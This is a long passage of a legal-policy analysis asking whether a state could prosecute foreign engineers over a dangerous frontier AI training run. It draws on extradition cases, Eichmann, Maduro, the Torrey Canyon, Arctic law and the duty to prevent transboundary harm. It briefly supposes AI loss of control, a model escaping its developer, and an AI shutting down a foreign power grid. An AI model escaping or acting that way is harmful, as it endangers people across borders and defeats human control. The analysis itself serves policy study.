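The United States would almost certainly protest if it were the host. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. It is therefore unlikely to accept limits set by one foreign parliament. The declaration of Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025, also commits the United States and its partners to protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control".

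China could easily find American statements to quote against such a protest, but the United States could answer that its chip rules are tied to American technology, whereas the claiming state contributed nothing to the training run. Although this is a weak defence of the chip rules, it is a reasonable objection to the AI claim.

China would probably protest too, in the language it used about Huawei. But it has defended Hong Kong's security law under the protective principle, which would make its objection harder to sustain. It could argue that separatism threatens a state and computation does not, but that would mean judging another country's view of its vital interests. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation, in which China would presumably have a large say. China might therefore tell the claiming state to raise its fears there.

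The host's allies would probably avoid taking the claiming state's side in public. Britain, Japan and Australia are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, and the British government has declined to ban superintelligence even at home. Their support for an American protest might still be lukewarm. Frazier (2025) reports in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* that Canada and other allies have become less willing to depend on American military technology. An ally that worried about American AI might say nothing, but its silence would not amount to agreement with the claiming state. The allies objected loudly in 1982 because their own factories would have lost the work, and they would have less reason to speak up for a data centre in California.

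Middle powers without leading developers might support the claim because they share the risk and own none of the companies, but many also want to build their own AI. Kurosaki cites an index that had counted nearly 130 national projects for AI free from foreign control, in more than 50 countries, by January 2026. Those governments would ask whether the new offence might one day apply to them. A threshold well above anything they planned to train would probably reassure some of them, but others would expect it to fall.

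Some middle-power leaders do want to act together. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers should combine, and that Canada was working with other democracies on AI to avoid a choice between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud-computing companies). His policy addresses dependence on them rather than superintelligence. Browne, the former British defence secretary, has proposed a coalition of states that ban superintelligence, which is closer to what the claiming state wants.

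A coalition of that kind would not need the protective principle at first, because each member would be regulating its own territory. The principle would become relevant only if the members wanted to apply the ban to a company in a country that had not joined. Governments that had agreed about the danger would probably find that step easier than governments acting alone, but some might leave the coalition to avoid a quarrel with the United States or China.

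The African Union has shown how countries with limited power can influence the law by acting together. Its 55 members have adopted a common position that a state acts unlawfully if it accesses computer infrastructure in another state without authorisation, even if it does no damage. Kurosaki argues that so many states now hold this view that the contrary one has become difficult to defend. But the members were seeking protection from foreign interference. A shared AI offence would require them to assert power over other countries, and many would dislike the precedent. Each year the UN General Assembly calls on states not to apply laws like the American sanctions on Cuba, whose effects abroad infringe the sovereignty of other states.

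States wary of foreign law being applied on their territory would probably oppose the claim in principle, even if they sympathised with a small country threatened by a superpower's company. They might also object to how the claiming state gathered its evidence. That state lacks evidence about the training run and might be tempted to hack into the data centre to get it. France and the African Union would call this a violation of sovereignty as soon as the hackers gained access. Britain does not accept that current international law contains such a rule, and the United States has avoided a clear answer. A claiming state that hacked the data centre would probably lose support among the governments most likely to sympathise with it.

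### Three possible claimants

The response would also depend heavily on who claimed jurisdiction. The table gives predictions for a small state acting alone, a major power acting against a rival, and thirty states with identical laws.

| | Small state alone | Major power against a rival | Thirty states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state's first response | Perhaps none until an arrest | Immediate protest, probably with retaliation | Early protest, and pressure on individual members |
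| Likely imitators | Few | The rival itself | Other states without leading developers |
| Suspected motive | Publicity or a payoff | Helping its own companies | Hostility to the host, if the members are all its opponents |
| Effect on custom | Very little | Uncertain | Some, but probably not enough to bind the host |

Although the small state's case is the most sincere, it has the least influence. Voetelink observes that even the United States cannot change international law on its own, so a country of 50 million certainly can't. Its best hope would be that its statute persuaded other states to pass similar ones.

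A major power could put real pressure on foreign companies, but its motives would be much easier to doubt. If the United States made frontier training in China a crime while letting its own companies continue, few governments would believe that it was only worried about safety. China might respond by criminalising American training on the same theory. Each of the two most important host states would then have claimed the power while denying that the other had it. Lawyers could cite the two statutes as support for the rule and the two protests as evidence against it. The protests would probably count for more at first, since each government would be rejecting the claim whenever it was the target.

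Thirty states would be less than a sixth of the UN's 193 members, but their claim would be harder to dismiss as peculiar to one government, especially if they came from several continents and included states friendly to the host state. Identical laws would also spare the company from thirty conflicting sets of rules, which it could fairly complain about. The host state could still refuse to accept the rule, and it would probably try to persuade the thirty states, one at a time, to repeal their laws.

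### Reciprocity

A state that claims a power over foreigners must expect other states to claim the same power over its own people. The European Community used this argument in 1982, when it complained that Reagan was demanding that European companies obey him in a way the United States would never allow its own companies to obey a foreign government. The Community based its complaint on two features of American law. American companies were forbidden to take part in foreign boycotts of friendly countries, a policy that grew out of the Arab League's boycott of Israel, and American courts would not enforce another government's penal laws.

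Other states could copy an American AI law almost word for word. Suppose Congress made it a crime to train a model in China using more than 10²⁶ operations, on the ground that such training threatened American security. China's legislature could pass the same text with the countries' names exchanged. American companies would have more to lose in other countries, because on Richardson and colleagues' figures they operate a much larger share of the data centres outside the United States than Chinese companies do. Any host government that chose to cooperate with Beijing could act against their local managers and equipment.

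The threat of reciprocity mainly deters a major power that wants to condemn its rival's training while continuing its own. It is much weaker against a government that has already stopped the same training at home. If the United States had banned its own companies from this training, a Chinese law against it would not prohibit anything those companies were still allowed to do.

The claiming state in the hypothetical case has no frontier developer, so it would not be hurt if other states passed the same AI law. But other governments could apply its reasoning to other activities. If endangering foreigners through a lawful activity is enough for jurisdiction, a neighbour downwind of the claiming state's nuclear power station could make it a crime to operate the reactor, and arrest the chief engineer if she visited.

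## What a state could do with the claim

Even if other governments accepted the claiming state's law, its police could not enter the data centre. The state could charge the people responsible and arrest them if they visited. It could also ask other countries to extradite them, seize any property within its reach, or try them in their absence. None of this would be likely to stop a four-month training run before it finished.

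### Warrants and travel

A court in the claiming state could issue a warrant on the first day of the run, but only that state's own police would have to act on it. The government could ask Interpol, the international police organisation, to circulate a "red notice", which asks police elsewhere to find and provisionally detain a suspect. Each country decides whether to comply. Interpol's constitution also bars it from political and military matters, and the host state would argue that a dispute over AI and national security is both.

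Some senior officials are immune even from a foreign arrest warrant while they hold office. In 2000 a Belgian judge issued one for the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, over speeches that allegedly incited racial killings. In the *Arrest Warrant* case (2002), the International Court of Justice held that Belgium had violated the minister's immunity merely by issuing and circulating the warrant, and ordered Belgium to cancel it. The claiming state therefore could not charge the host's sitting president or foreign minister with approving the run, though the company's directors and engineers have no such immunity.

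A warrant can restrict someone's movements for years without leading to an arrest. Resar quotes Samuel Chu, the American wanted by Hong Kong's police, who wrote in 2023 that he could not return to the city "without being arrested or jailed". Chu had reasons to go back, but an AI engineer could easily avoid one country of 50 million people, unless she also risked arrest in the places where researchers in her field usually meet.

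### Extradition and its barriers

That risk depends on extradition, the formal transfer of a suspect from one country to another, usually under a treaty. The host state would almost certainly refuse, since it permitted the run. Many countries, including China, also do not extradite their own citizens. The claiming state would have a better chance if the engineer were attending a conference in a third country.

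A court there would normally apply dual criminality, asking whether her conduct would have been a crime if it had happened in that country. It would not have been if frontier training is lawful there. Even a third country that bans such training at home might refuse. The 1957 European Convention on Extradition lets a country refuse extradition for an offence committed outside the requesting state if its own law would not cover that kind of offence when committed abroad. The third country might therefore need both a similar ban and a similar claim to apply it to foreigners abroad.

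Most extradition treaties also exempt political offences. Treason and spying are the standard examples, because they injure only a government. Courts have sometimes extended the exemption to ordinary crimes committed during a political struggle. In *Castioni* (1891), English judges refused to return a man who had shot a Swiss official during an uprising in the canton of Ticino.

The engineer has no political aim, so her lawyers would have to argue that the offence itself is political. The claiming state might unintentionally help them, because to fit the protective principle it has to describe the run as a threat to its security, which makes the offence sound more like treason. It could instead charge her with recklessly endangering life, a crime that many countries recognise. That would make extradition somewhat easier but weaken the argument for jurisdiction, because endangering private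 citizens is not enough for the protective principle.

### The Meng Wanzhou case

The United States tried for almost three years to extradite Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of Huawei, from Canada. American prosecutors said she had misled the bank HSBC at a meeting in Hong Kong in August 2013 about Huawei's relationship with Skycom, a company that did business in Iran. According to Lawfare, they alleged that this put HSBC at risk of penalties for breaking US sanctions. A New York court issued a warrant on 22 August 2018, and Canadian police arrested Meng on 1 December while she was changing planes in Vancouver. The charges, published the following month, included bank fraud, wire fraud and conspiracy.

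Meng was a Chinese citizen who had spoken to HSBC, a British bank, in Hong Kong. The United States based its jurisdiction mainly on dollar payments that HSBC had cleared through the American banking system, which is a territorial link, though a weak one. According to Courthouse News, her lawyers replied that the United States had "no real interest in policing private dealings" on the other side of the world.

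China retaliated by detaining two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, on 10 December 2018, nine days after the arrest. China later accused both of spying, and in August 2021 a Chinese court sentenced Spavor to 11 years in prison.

In Vancouver, Meng argued that the prosecution was really an attempt to enforce American sanctions on Iran, which Canada had expressly rejected (OCCRP's *Canada Presses on With Huawei Extradition Case*). In May 2020 Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes ruled against her. Holmes reasoned that the allegation was essentially of a false statement to a bank, which is fraud in Canada too, and that the sanctions only explained why the statement had put the bank at risk.

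Holmes recognised that this reasoning might go too far. According to National Magazine's *Extradition ruling almost certain to be challenged*, she considered the case of Anderson, an escaped slave whom the United States had tried to recover from Canada. In theory, a foreign slavery law might also form the background to a fraud charge. But she thought American sanctions were not fundamentally opposed to Canadian values in the way slavery was, and she noted that Canada's justice minister must refuse any extradition that would be "unjust or oppressive".

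The ruling would help the claiming state only if that state could accuse someone of a familiar crime. Suppose it asked the company for safety information and a director lied in reply. Almost every country punishes fraud, and lying to a foreign government's officials is close to the established uses of the protective principle. But the company could avoid a fraud charge by not replying.

Holmes's decision settled only one of many arguments. The Advocate, a Vancouver legal magazine, lists separate rulings on evidence about how border officers had treated Meng, on whether broadcasters could film a hearing, and on confidential documents. Her lawyers also argued that the United States had exceeded its jurisdiction under international law, but the case ended before the court decided that point.

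On 24 September 2021, Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors. She accepted that she had made untrue statements about Skycom but pleaded not guilty, and the United States withdrew its extradition request. She flew home that day, and China released Kovrig and Spavor, who had spent more than 1,000 days in detention. American prosecutors later dropped the charges against Meng.

The table compares these dates with a four-month training run that starts on the day of the warrant.

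| Event in the Meng case | Days after the warrant | Stage of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| New York court issues the warrant | 0 | The run begins |
| Canadian police arrest Meng | 101 | About three weeks remain |
| Holmes rules on dual criminality | 644 | The run ended about 17 months ago |
| Meng flies home | 1,129 | The run ended about 33 months ago |

In that time the company could have completed nine such runs one after another. Most of the first run would have been over even before the arrest, and arresting one executive does not shut down a data centre. The United States also had advantages that the claiming state would lack, including an extradition treaty with a close ally and a charge that Canadian law recognised.

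Canada suffered many of the consequences of an American prosecution. A third country considering the arrest of an AI engineer would expect similar trouble if the host state were powerful, and would have less reason to accept it for a country of 50 million than for the United States.

### Fines and trials in absence

A state might get a conviction sooner by trying the defendant in their absence. Some countries allow this, although the Harvard draft would forbid it for foreigners charged under the protective principle. The European Court of Human Rights accepts such trials within limits. A defendant who did not know about the proceedings, and had not given up the right to attend, must generally be able to get a fresh hearing.

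The Dutch trial over flight MH17 shows what a trial in the defendants' absence can achieve. In November 2022, eight years after the aircraft came down, the court convicted three men of murder and sentenced them to life imprisonment. Russia has not handed any of them over, but the trial put a large body of evidence on record, and relatives of the dead addressed the court. An AI trial would be less informative, because the company would hold most of the evidence and have no reason to send it.

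The court could also fine the company, but in the hypothetical case the company has no property in the claiming state to seize, and courts elsewhere would be unlikely to collect the fine. The US Supreme Court wrote in *The Antelope* in 1825 that the "Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and many legal systems follow a similar rule.

The fine would matter if the company later wanted to do business in the claiming state, which could then seize its bank accounts, patents and customer payments there. But if the law set a fine of 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, as the British draft bill does, and the claiming state would provide 1 per cent of the company's sales, the fine would equal ten years of sales there. The company would probably stay away, and the state's residents would lose access to its products. A much smaller fine might give the company a reason to pay and cooperate.

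### Eichmann and seizure by force

A government that cannot get custody of a suspect legally may be tempted to abduct her. Israel abducted Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, and based its jurisdiction to try him partly on the protective principle.

In *Judgment in the Trial of Adolf Eichmann* (1961), the District Court of Jerusalem based its jurisdiction on universality, because of the nature of the crimes, and on the protective principle, which it described as the right of a victim nation to try "any who assault its existence". Eichmann's lawyer objected that Israel had not existed during the war and so had no interests to protect. The court answered that the relevant interest was Israel's in 1950, when it passed the law under which Eichmann was tried.

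The court's reasoning gives limited help to a government that fears for its country's survival, although such a government would find this language attractive. The court accepted that there must be a "linking point" between the state and the crime. It quoted the German scholar Dahm, who would let a state punish only acts that "concern it more than they concern other States". A crime intended to exterminate the Jewish people met that test for Israel, but a training run that endangers every country equally would fail it because it concerns no state more than the others.

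The Supreme Court of Israel relied mainly on universality when it rejected Eichmann's appeal. In its *Eichmann Appeals Judgement* (1962), it said that it fully agreed with the lower court about the protective principle, but that some of the crimes had been against Poles, Slovenes, Czechs and Roma. It also noted that no country where the crimes took place had protested against a trial in Israel. Their silence suggests that other states accepted Israel's jurisdiction, but it is unclear on which ground.

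The abduction was a separate matter. Argentina complained to the UN Security Council, which adopted *Security Council resolution 138 (1960)* by eight votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining and Argentina not voting. The resolution asked Israel to make "appropriate reparation" and warned that repeating such acts might endanger international peace, but it did not tell Israel to send Eichmann back. Carson (1960), in *Security Council Censures Israel; Everybody Hates Nazis*, called the resolution a face-saving formula under which Argentina gave up its demand for his return.

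Argentina and Israel declared the incident settled in August 1960. The Israeli courts later held that the abduction had violated Argentina's rights, not Eichmann's, and that Argentina had waived its claim. If the claiming state abducted the engineer, it could not expect the host state to be as forgiving. Argentina had no wish to defend what Eichmann had done, whereas the host state had permitted the engineer's work and would want her back.

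### Noriega and Maduro

The United States has twice used its armed forces to bring a foreign leader to trial. In December 1989 it invaded Panama, whose military ruler, Manuel Noriega, was under indictment in Florida for drug trafficking. The UN General Assembly called the invasion a flagrant violation of international law. Noriega surrendered on 3 January 1990. A federal judge in Miami rejected his claim to head-of-state immunity, partly because he had never officially held that position, according to ThePrint. A jury convicted him in 1992, and an appeals court upheld the verdict.

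On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores. Prosecutors in New York had charged him with offences including conspiracy to import cocaine. In October they added conspiracy to commit torture. Both defendants have pleaded not guilty.

By early December no court had ruled on Maduro and Flores's claims to immunity. In March the judge had refused for the time being to dismiss the case, but that dispute was about whether Venezuela could pay Maduro's lawyers (Daily Sabah, 2026). The judge died in October. *New York Prosecutors Strengthen Case Against Nicolás Maduro and Cilia Flores' Immunity Claims* (Torres, 2026) reports that the judge's successor will hear the immunity motions on 17 December and that any trial would begin on 14 June 2027. In another motion, the defence argues that the case is in the wrong New York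 district because the couple arrived under arrest in Brooklyn.

Maduro's lawyers say he was a sitting head of state, and they cite the *Arrest Warrant* case. Prosecutors reply that the United States has not recognised him as president since 2019 and that American courts must accept the US president's decision about recognition. France's highest court rejected that kind of argument in 2025, reasoning that if immunity depended on recognition, any state could prosecute a foreign leader by refusing to recognise him.

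The unlawful seizure of Nicolás Maduro will probably not in itself prevent his trial. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Is Nicolás Maduro Immune from Prosecution in U.S. Courts?* says there is no doubt that the seizure violated international law. But under the Ker-Frisbie doctrine, a US court may try a defendant however he came before it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 1886 to a man abducted from Peru, and in 1992 to one kidnapped from Mexico at the US government's behest.

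Some other countries' courts are less willing to overlook an abduction. In 1991 South Africa's highest court overturned the conviction of an anti-apartheid activist whom agents had abducted from Swaziland. In 1993 the House of Lords held that English courts could refuse to try a man if the authorities had deliberately bypassed extradition to bring him to Britain. According to the blog, international law probably does not oblige courts to reject such prosecutions, because the courts that have rejected them do not seem to have thought they had to.

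So if the claiming state kidnapped the engineer, its own courts might well try her. The trial would not make the kidnapping lawful, and the host state could still demand her return and reparation. A conviction would also not prove that the protective principle covers training runs. The American drug cases don't show that it does, because cocaine sent to the United States has effects there, so prosecutors can rely on the effects principle instead. The claiming state would also have to be capable of such a raid in a country with a leading AI industry.

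### Why sabotage would need a different legal ground

A government might attack the training run instead of pursuing the staff. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that if one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage might range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and that the threat could keep the peace if governments made clear what would provoke a response. They also recommend building data centres far from cities.

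This is a theory about how states will behave when they fear for their survival, and it may be right even if the behaviour is illegal. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. A company training a model is not carrying out an armed attack. The Council could in principle treat a training run as a threat to peace, but the United States and China can both veto its resolutions.

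The closest precedent counts against sabotage. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad, because Israel feared that the reactor would be used to make atomic bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The evidence of danger was arguably better than it would be for an AI training run, since the physics of nuclear weapons was well understood.

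Covert interference that damages nothing physical may fall short of force, but it still needs a justification. The claiming state might call it a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop breaking the law. It would then have to show that the host state was in breach, perhaps of the duty to regulate AI that Druzin and colleagues propose. Countermeasures must also be proportionate and may not involve force. The state might also plead necessity, but it would face the difficulties over imminence already described.

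Charging the engineers would not strengthen any of these arguments. A crime by a private company is not an armed attack by the government that permitted it, and a state cannot gain a right to bomb or hack a building by criminalizing what happens inside it.

### Deterring staff and investors

Even a law too slow to stop a training run can influence people who consider it before the run begins. Senior researchers are scarce and often travel. Some may prefer not to work for an employer whose projects expose them to arrest, especially if they already have doubts about those projects. But if the state prosecutes only directors it has personally warned, as fairness probably requires, most researchers would not be at risk of prosecution.

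Investors would also notice the charges. A company that sells shares to the public may have to disclose them as a risk, and lenders and insurers may ask for stricter terms. The claiming state could add to the pressure by forbidding its own banks and pension funds to invest in the company, which would require only its ordinary jurisdiction over territory and nationals. One country of this size would seldom raise a large company's costs much, though a warrant for the chief executive might delay a share sale.

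The charges might matter most as a public statement that the conduct is wrong. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies, though it had little hope of arresting them. The indictment made its complaint specific and public. In September 2015 the two countries' presidents agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. But the United States had also threatened sanctions shortly before the agreement, and the claiming state could not make a comparable threat.

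Frontier companies train one model after another, so a prosecution that begins too late to affect the current training run might still affect the next. A director who has spent a year unable to travel freely may agree to outside testing of the next model. That hope is reasonable if the danger builds up over several generations of AI, but the prosecution will have done nothing to prevent a loss of control that results from the current run.

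## When one state's claim becomes a shared rule

A danger that threatens every country gives no single country a special reason to punish those who cause it, and no country can remove the danger through its own criminal law. This objection would hold even if the claiming state had perfect evidence about the training run.

In *Unilateral Jurisdiction and Global Values*, Ryngaert (2015) observes that protective jurisdiction has met little opposition because it depends on a link to one particular state, whose security is at stake. If the run endangers every country equally, that reason for tolerating the principle no longer applies.

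Resar argues that self-protection does not work against global threats such as climate change, pandemics and terrorism because they are too large for any one state. Even a country with a leading AI industry could do little alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused its own AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. A state that can only issue warrants against one foreign company would gain less time than a US pause would.

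The claiming state can reply that a law can be worth having even if it doesn't remove a danger completely, as with laws against counterfeiting. But catching even one forger reduces the number of counterfeit notes, whereas if the law stopped one company's training run, a rival could soon carry out a similar one.

The Harvard drafters expected the protective principle to fade. In a passage Resar quotes, they called it "indispensable unless and until" states recognised a duty to give each other's interests a minimum of protection, and acted on it. *Harvard Research* reprints an 1883 resolution containing a similar idea. In it, the Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars, accepted that a state could punish foreigners for endangering its security from abroad, but only if the criminal law of the place where they acted did not cover what they had done. The Institute dropped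 that condition in 1931.

On the 1883 view, the protective principle fills gaps in other countries' laws. That helps the claiming state if the host state has no law on dangerous training. But a host state that had examined the training run and licensed it would say that its law had no gap and that the claiming state merely disliked its decision.

Resar takes the drafters' prediction further, arguing that states will protect each other because their own safety depends on it. Resar's main example is Resolution 1373, which the UN Security Council adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It required all member states to change their laws to fight terrorism, including by making it a crime to finance attacks. Governments could have relied on their own laws against terrorists abroad, but they chose a common framework.

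That framework came only after nearly 3,000 people had died. No permanent member of the Council opposed it, but the United States or China might oppose one on AI. And if governments agreed only after a loss of control over AI, it would be too late.

### Acting alone for a common interest

Ryngaert defends states that act alone after joint action has failed. A global public good, such as a stable climate, is one that nobody can be excluded from and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. Each government is tempted to leave others to provide such goods, and any government can refuse to join a treaty. A state that applies its own law to foreign companies can sometimes reach the free riders without waiting for their governments to agree.

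Some public goods exist only if every country contributes. Avoiding a loss of control over AI may be one of them, since a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. One country that refuses to cooperate could then defeat everyone else's efforts, which strengthens the case for asserting jurisdiction over companies there.

Critics usually complain that powerful states present their own interests as everyone's. Ryngaert quotes a famous version, "whoever invokes humanity, wants to cheat". He answers that powerful states dominate treaty negotiations too, and that acting alone may spare weaker states some humiliating compromises. He admits that in practice mostly strong states have acted alone, partly because weak ones fear retaliation. A country of 50 million challenging an AI superpower would have good reason to fear retaliation.

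Ryngaert's case is stronger when a state enforces a value that states have already agreed on. In 2014 South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered the police to investigate torture allegedly committed in Zimbabwe. It reasoned that torture is such a grave international crime that South Africa had a substantial connection to it. One country therefore had jurisdiction over a wrong that concerned every country, but a treaty had already made torture a crime, whereas no treaty condemns frontier training. Where there is no agreed norm, Ryngaert would justify a state's acting alone by the good consequences for the world, and the host state would dispute that stopping the training run had good consequences.

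Ryngaert also acknowledges that, on the orthodox view, such a claim stays illegal until other states accept it, which they sometimes do. From 1952 Iceland extended its control over fishing further and further from its coast, which led to the "Cod Wars" with Britain. The law of the sea now gives every coastal state an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 nautical miles. Iceland had a coastguard that could harass British trawlers, and many other coastal states wanted similar zones of their own. The states that host AI companies have no comparable reason to want foreign parliaments to regulate their data centres.

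The European Union had less success with aircraft emissions. Its law required airlines to account for the emissions of an entire flight to or from a European airport, including the part outside European airspace. The EU's top court upheld the law in 2011, reasoning that landing or taking off in Europe was a sufficient territorial link. Other governments objected so strongly that the EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights in 2012 and then limited it to emissions within European airspace. The EU returned to negotiations in the International Civil Aviation Organization, which adopted a worldwide offsetting scheme in 2016.

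By acting alone, the EU therefore probably helped to produce an agreement, but it had to withdraw the disputed part of its law along the way. It also had leverage, because airlines could not avoid the law without giving up European airports, whereas the company in the hypothetical case needs nothing from the claiming state.

### The *Torrey Canyon*

On 18 March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil, struck a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. The reef lay outside British territorial waters, which then extended three miles from the coast. Salvage crews failed to refloat the tanker, and its hull began to break up. Ten days after the accident, British aircraft started bombing the wreck to burn the oil still on board.

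Using force against a foreign ship is normally much harder to justify than passing a law, yet no government protested. A convention signed in Brussels in 1969 then gave coastal states a general power to intervene on the high seas when a shipping accident poses a "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution to their coasts. Except in extreme urgency, they must first consult the flag state. Their measures must be proportionate, and they must pay compensation if they do more damage than reasonably necessary. In 1973 governments extended the power to other harmful substances.

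Several facts made the bombing easy to accept. Oil was already washing up on Cornish beaches, so nobody had to rely on a forecast. Britain had tried milder measures, and it was obviously one of the countries most at risk. The crew had left, and Liberia had little reason to defend a wrecked ship.

The training run has none of these features. A closer equivalent would be a model that had already escaped its developer and was running on computers nobody wanted to defend. A licensed run in a working data centre is more like a tanker on an ordinary voyage, over which the 1969 convention gives coastal states no power.

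The location matters most. The wreck lay on the high seas, where no state is sovereign, and the convention applies only there. If the tanker had run aground in a French harbour, the convention would not have allowed Britain to bomb it, however much oil was drifting towards Cornwall. The data centre, like a ship in that harbour, is within another state's territory.

### Canada's Arctic law

In 1969 the *Manhattan*, an American tanker strengthened for ice, crossed the Northwest Passage to test a route for Alaskan oil. Canada feared that a spill in such cold water could do lasting damage. The next year its parliament passed the Arctic Waters Pollution Prevention Act, which applied Canadian pollution rules to ships up to 100 nautical miles from its Arctic coast.

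The United States said it could "neither accept nor acquiesce in" the claim. It warned that other countries might then claim parts of the high seas for their own purposes, some of them unreasonable. Canada changed its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction so that nobody could challenge the law there. This suggests that a government can sincerely fear a danger while doubting that existing law supports its claim.

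Twelve years later the claim had become a treaty rule, article 234 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Canada, the Soviet Union and the United States worked out most of its text. The article lets coastal states make and enforce pollution rules for ships in ice-covered parts of their exclusive economic zones. The rules must treat all countries' ships alike, have due regard to navigation, and follow the best available scientific evidence. The United States has never joined the convention, but it supported this article.

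The Arctic law is the more useful precedent on timing because Canada acted before any major spill. Article 234 expressly covers pollution that could cause irreversible harm, so governments were willing to let a state regulate foreigners to prevent a disaster that had not happened.

But Canada's position differed from the claiming state's in other ways. The ice and the coast gave Canada a special interest that a distant state could not claim. The Soviet Union, with its own long Arctic coast, wanted the same power. In the convention, the United States obtained limits on that power and protection for its ships' passage through straits elsewhere. Canada could offer a bargain because states were negotiating many subjects at once. The claiming state would need allies before it could arrange a similar bargain.

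In the waters off Cornwall and northern Canada, coastal states gained a limited power that restricted a freedom all countries had shared. Neither precedent gave a state power over what happened on another state's land. The claiming state wants such a power, which would directly reduce the host state's authority over its own territory. That is a much larger concession, and a government that makes it will normally want to do so by treaty.

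### Protective jurisdiction by treaty

Governments have already made such concessions for some crimes. The UN Convention against Corruption, adopted in 2003, has more than 190 parties. Article 42 allows a party to claim jurisdiction over a corruption offence "committed against the State Party", even if a foreigner commits it abroad. For example, if a foreign businessman bribes a Kenyan minister in Dubai, Kenya may prosecute him on the ground that he committed the offence against Kenya. The UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, uses the same words in article 22.

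These clauses solve several problems for the claiming state. The parties have agreed which conduct is criminal, so no government has to decide alone what threatens it. They must also punish the main offences under their own laws, which makes dual criminality much easier to satisfy. But both conventions leave the ban on enforcement abroad in place.

However, neither convention covers the training run. The cybercrime convention requires intent for offences such as illegal access to computer systems. Its article on criminal tools covers only programs designed or adapted primarily for such offences, which excludes a general-purpose model. If the model later escaped and broke into a ministry's computers, the developers would still lack the required intent.

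A future AI treaty could adapt the clause to cover a suitable offence, such as continuing a run above an agreed limit without authorisation. Its drafters would need to change the phrase "committed against the State Party", because an offence that endangers everyone is arguably an offence against every party. Under the corruption convention, governments investigating the same conduct are meant to consult each other. For an AI offence with nearly 200 potential prosecutors, a better rule would give the host state the first opportunity to prosecute and let another party do so only if the host state failed to act. This resembles the 1883 resolution, except that the parties would agree on the offence instead of each state relying on its own view of its security.

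A host state that wanted to protect its AI industry could stay out of such a treaty, and the claiming state would again have to rely on customary law.

### The host state's duty to prevent harm

Customary law does restrict the host state in another way, by requiring every state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause serious harm in other countries. In 1941, the *Trail Smelter* arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that had damaged farmland in Washington state. The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of serious injury.

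The duty later came to include risks as well as damage. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) apply to lawful activities, so an affected state need not argue that the activity is illegal. They cover both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. Under the articles, the host state should require authorisation for the activity, assess the risk, and notify and consult the states likely to be affected. If a dispute lasts more than six months, any of the states involved can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission.

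In an earlier draft, the International Law Commission explained that the duty to notify covers risks discovered only after an activity has begun, as well as those inherent in it. A host state that learned of alarming test results in the third month of a four-month training run would therefore have to warn other countries then, even if the run had looked safe at the start.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied this duty to climate change in an advisory opinion, holding that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. The court said the standard is stringent because the threat is grave. A state may breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies or by granting licences to explore for fossil fuels. The court treated the duty as owed to the whole international community. Advisory opinions do not bind governments, but the judges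 were unanimous.

The argument for applying the duty to AI is that a frontier training run is a private activity the host state can regulate, the possible harm would cross every border, and the court said scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from taking precautions. The opinion also makes it harder for a host state to argue that no one has a legal interest in a danger that threatens everyone. It supports the precautionary part of Druzin and colleagues' argument that states must regulate AI.

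But the climate case had advantages that an AI case would lack. The judges could rely on decades of scientific assessments that governments had approved, while experts on loss of control disagree about whether the danger is substantial. The court was also interpreting a duty to protect the environment. The International Law Commission's articles also cover harm to people and property, but only when it comes through an activity's "physical consequences". Fumes from a smelter qualify. An AI that shut down a foreign power grid would also have physical effects, but they would reach the other country through computer networks and the model's own actions, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts.

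Even if the duty covers AI, a breach would entitle the claiming state only to demand compliance from the host state, not to prosecute the engineers. Ryngaert makes the same point about duties owed to the international community as a whole, which let uninjured states complain of a breach but do not by themselves allow those states to prosecute anyone.

Complaints of this kind can still be effective. Belgium sued Senegal for failing to prosecute or extradite Chad's former ruler, Hissène Habré, who was accused of torture. After the International Court of Justice ruled for Belgium in 2012, Senegal set up a special court to try him. But Belgium and Senegal had both accepted the International Court's jurisdiction, and it would probably never hear a suit against the United States or China over AI.

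The duty would be most useful for obtaining information. Before any indictment, the claiming state could ask the host state for its risk assessment and for consultations while the run was still under way. The host state could withhold national security information and industrial secrets, as the articles allow, but it would have to give its reasons. If it refused to say anything, the claiming state could more easily persuade other governments that it had tried the ordinary route first.

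### The draft superintelligence agreement

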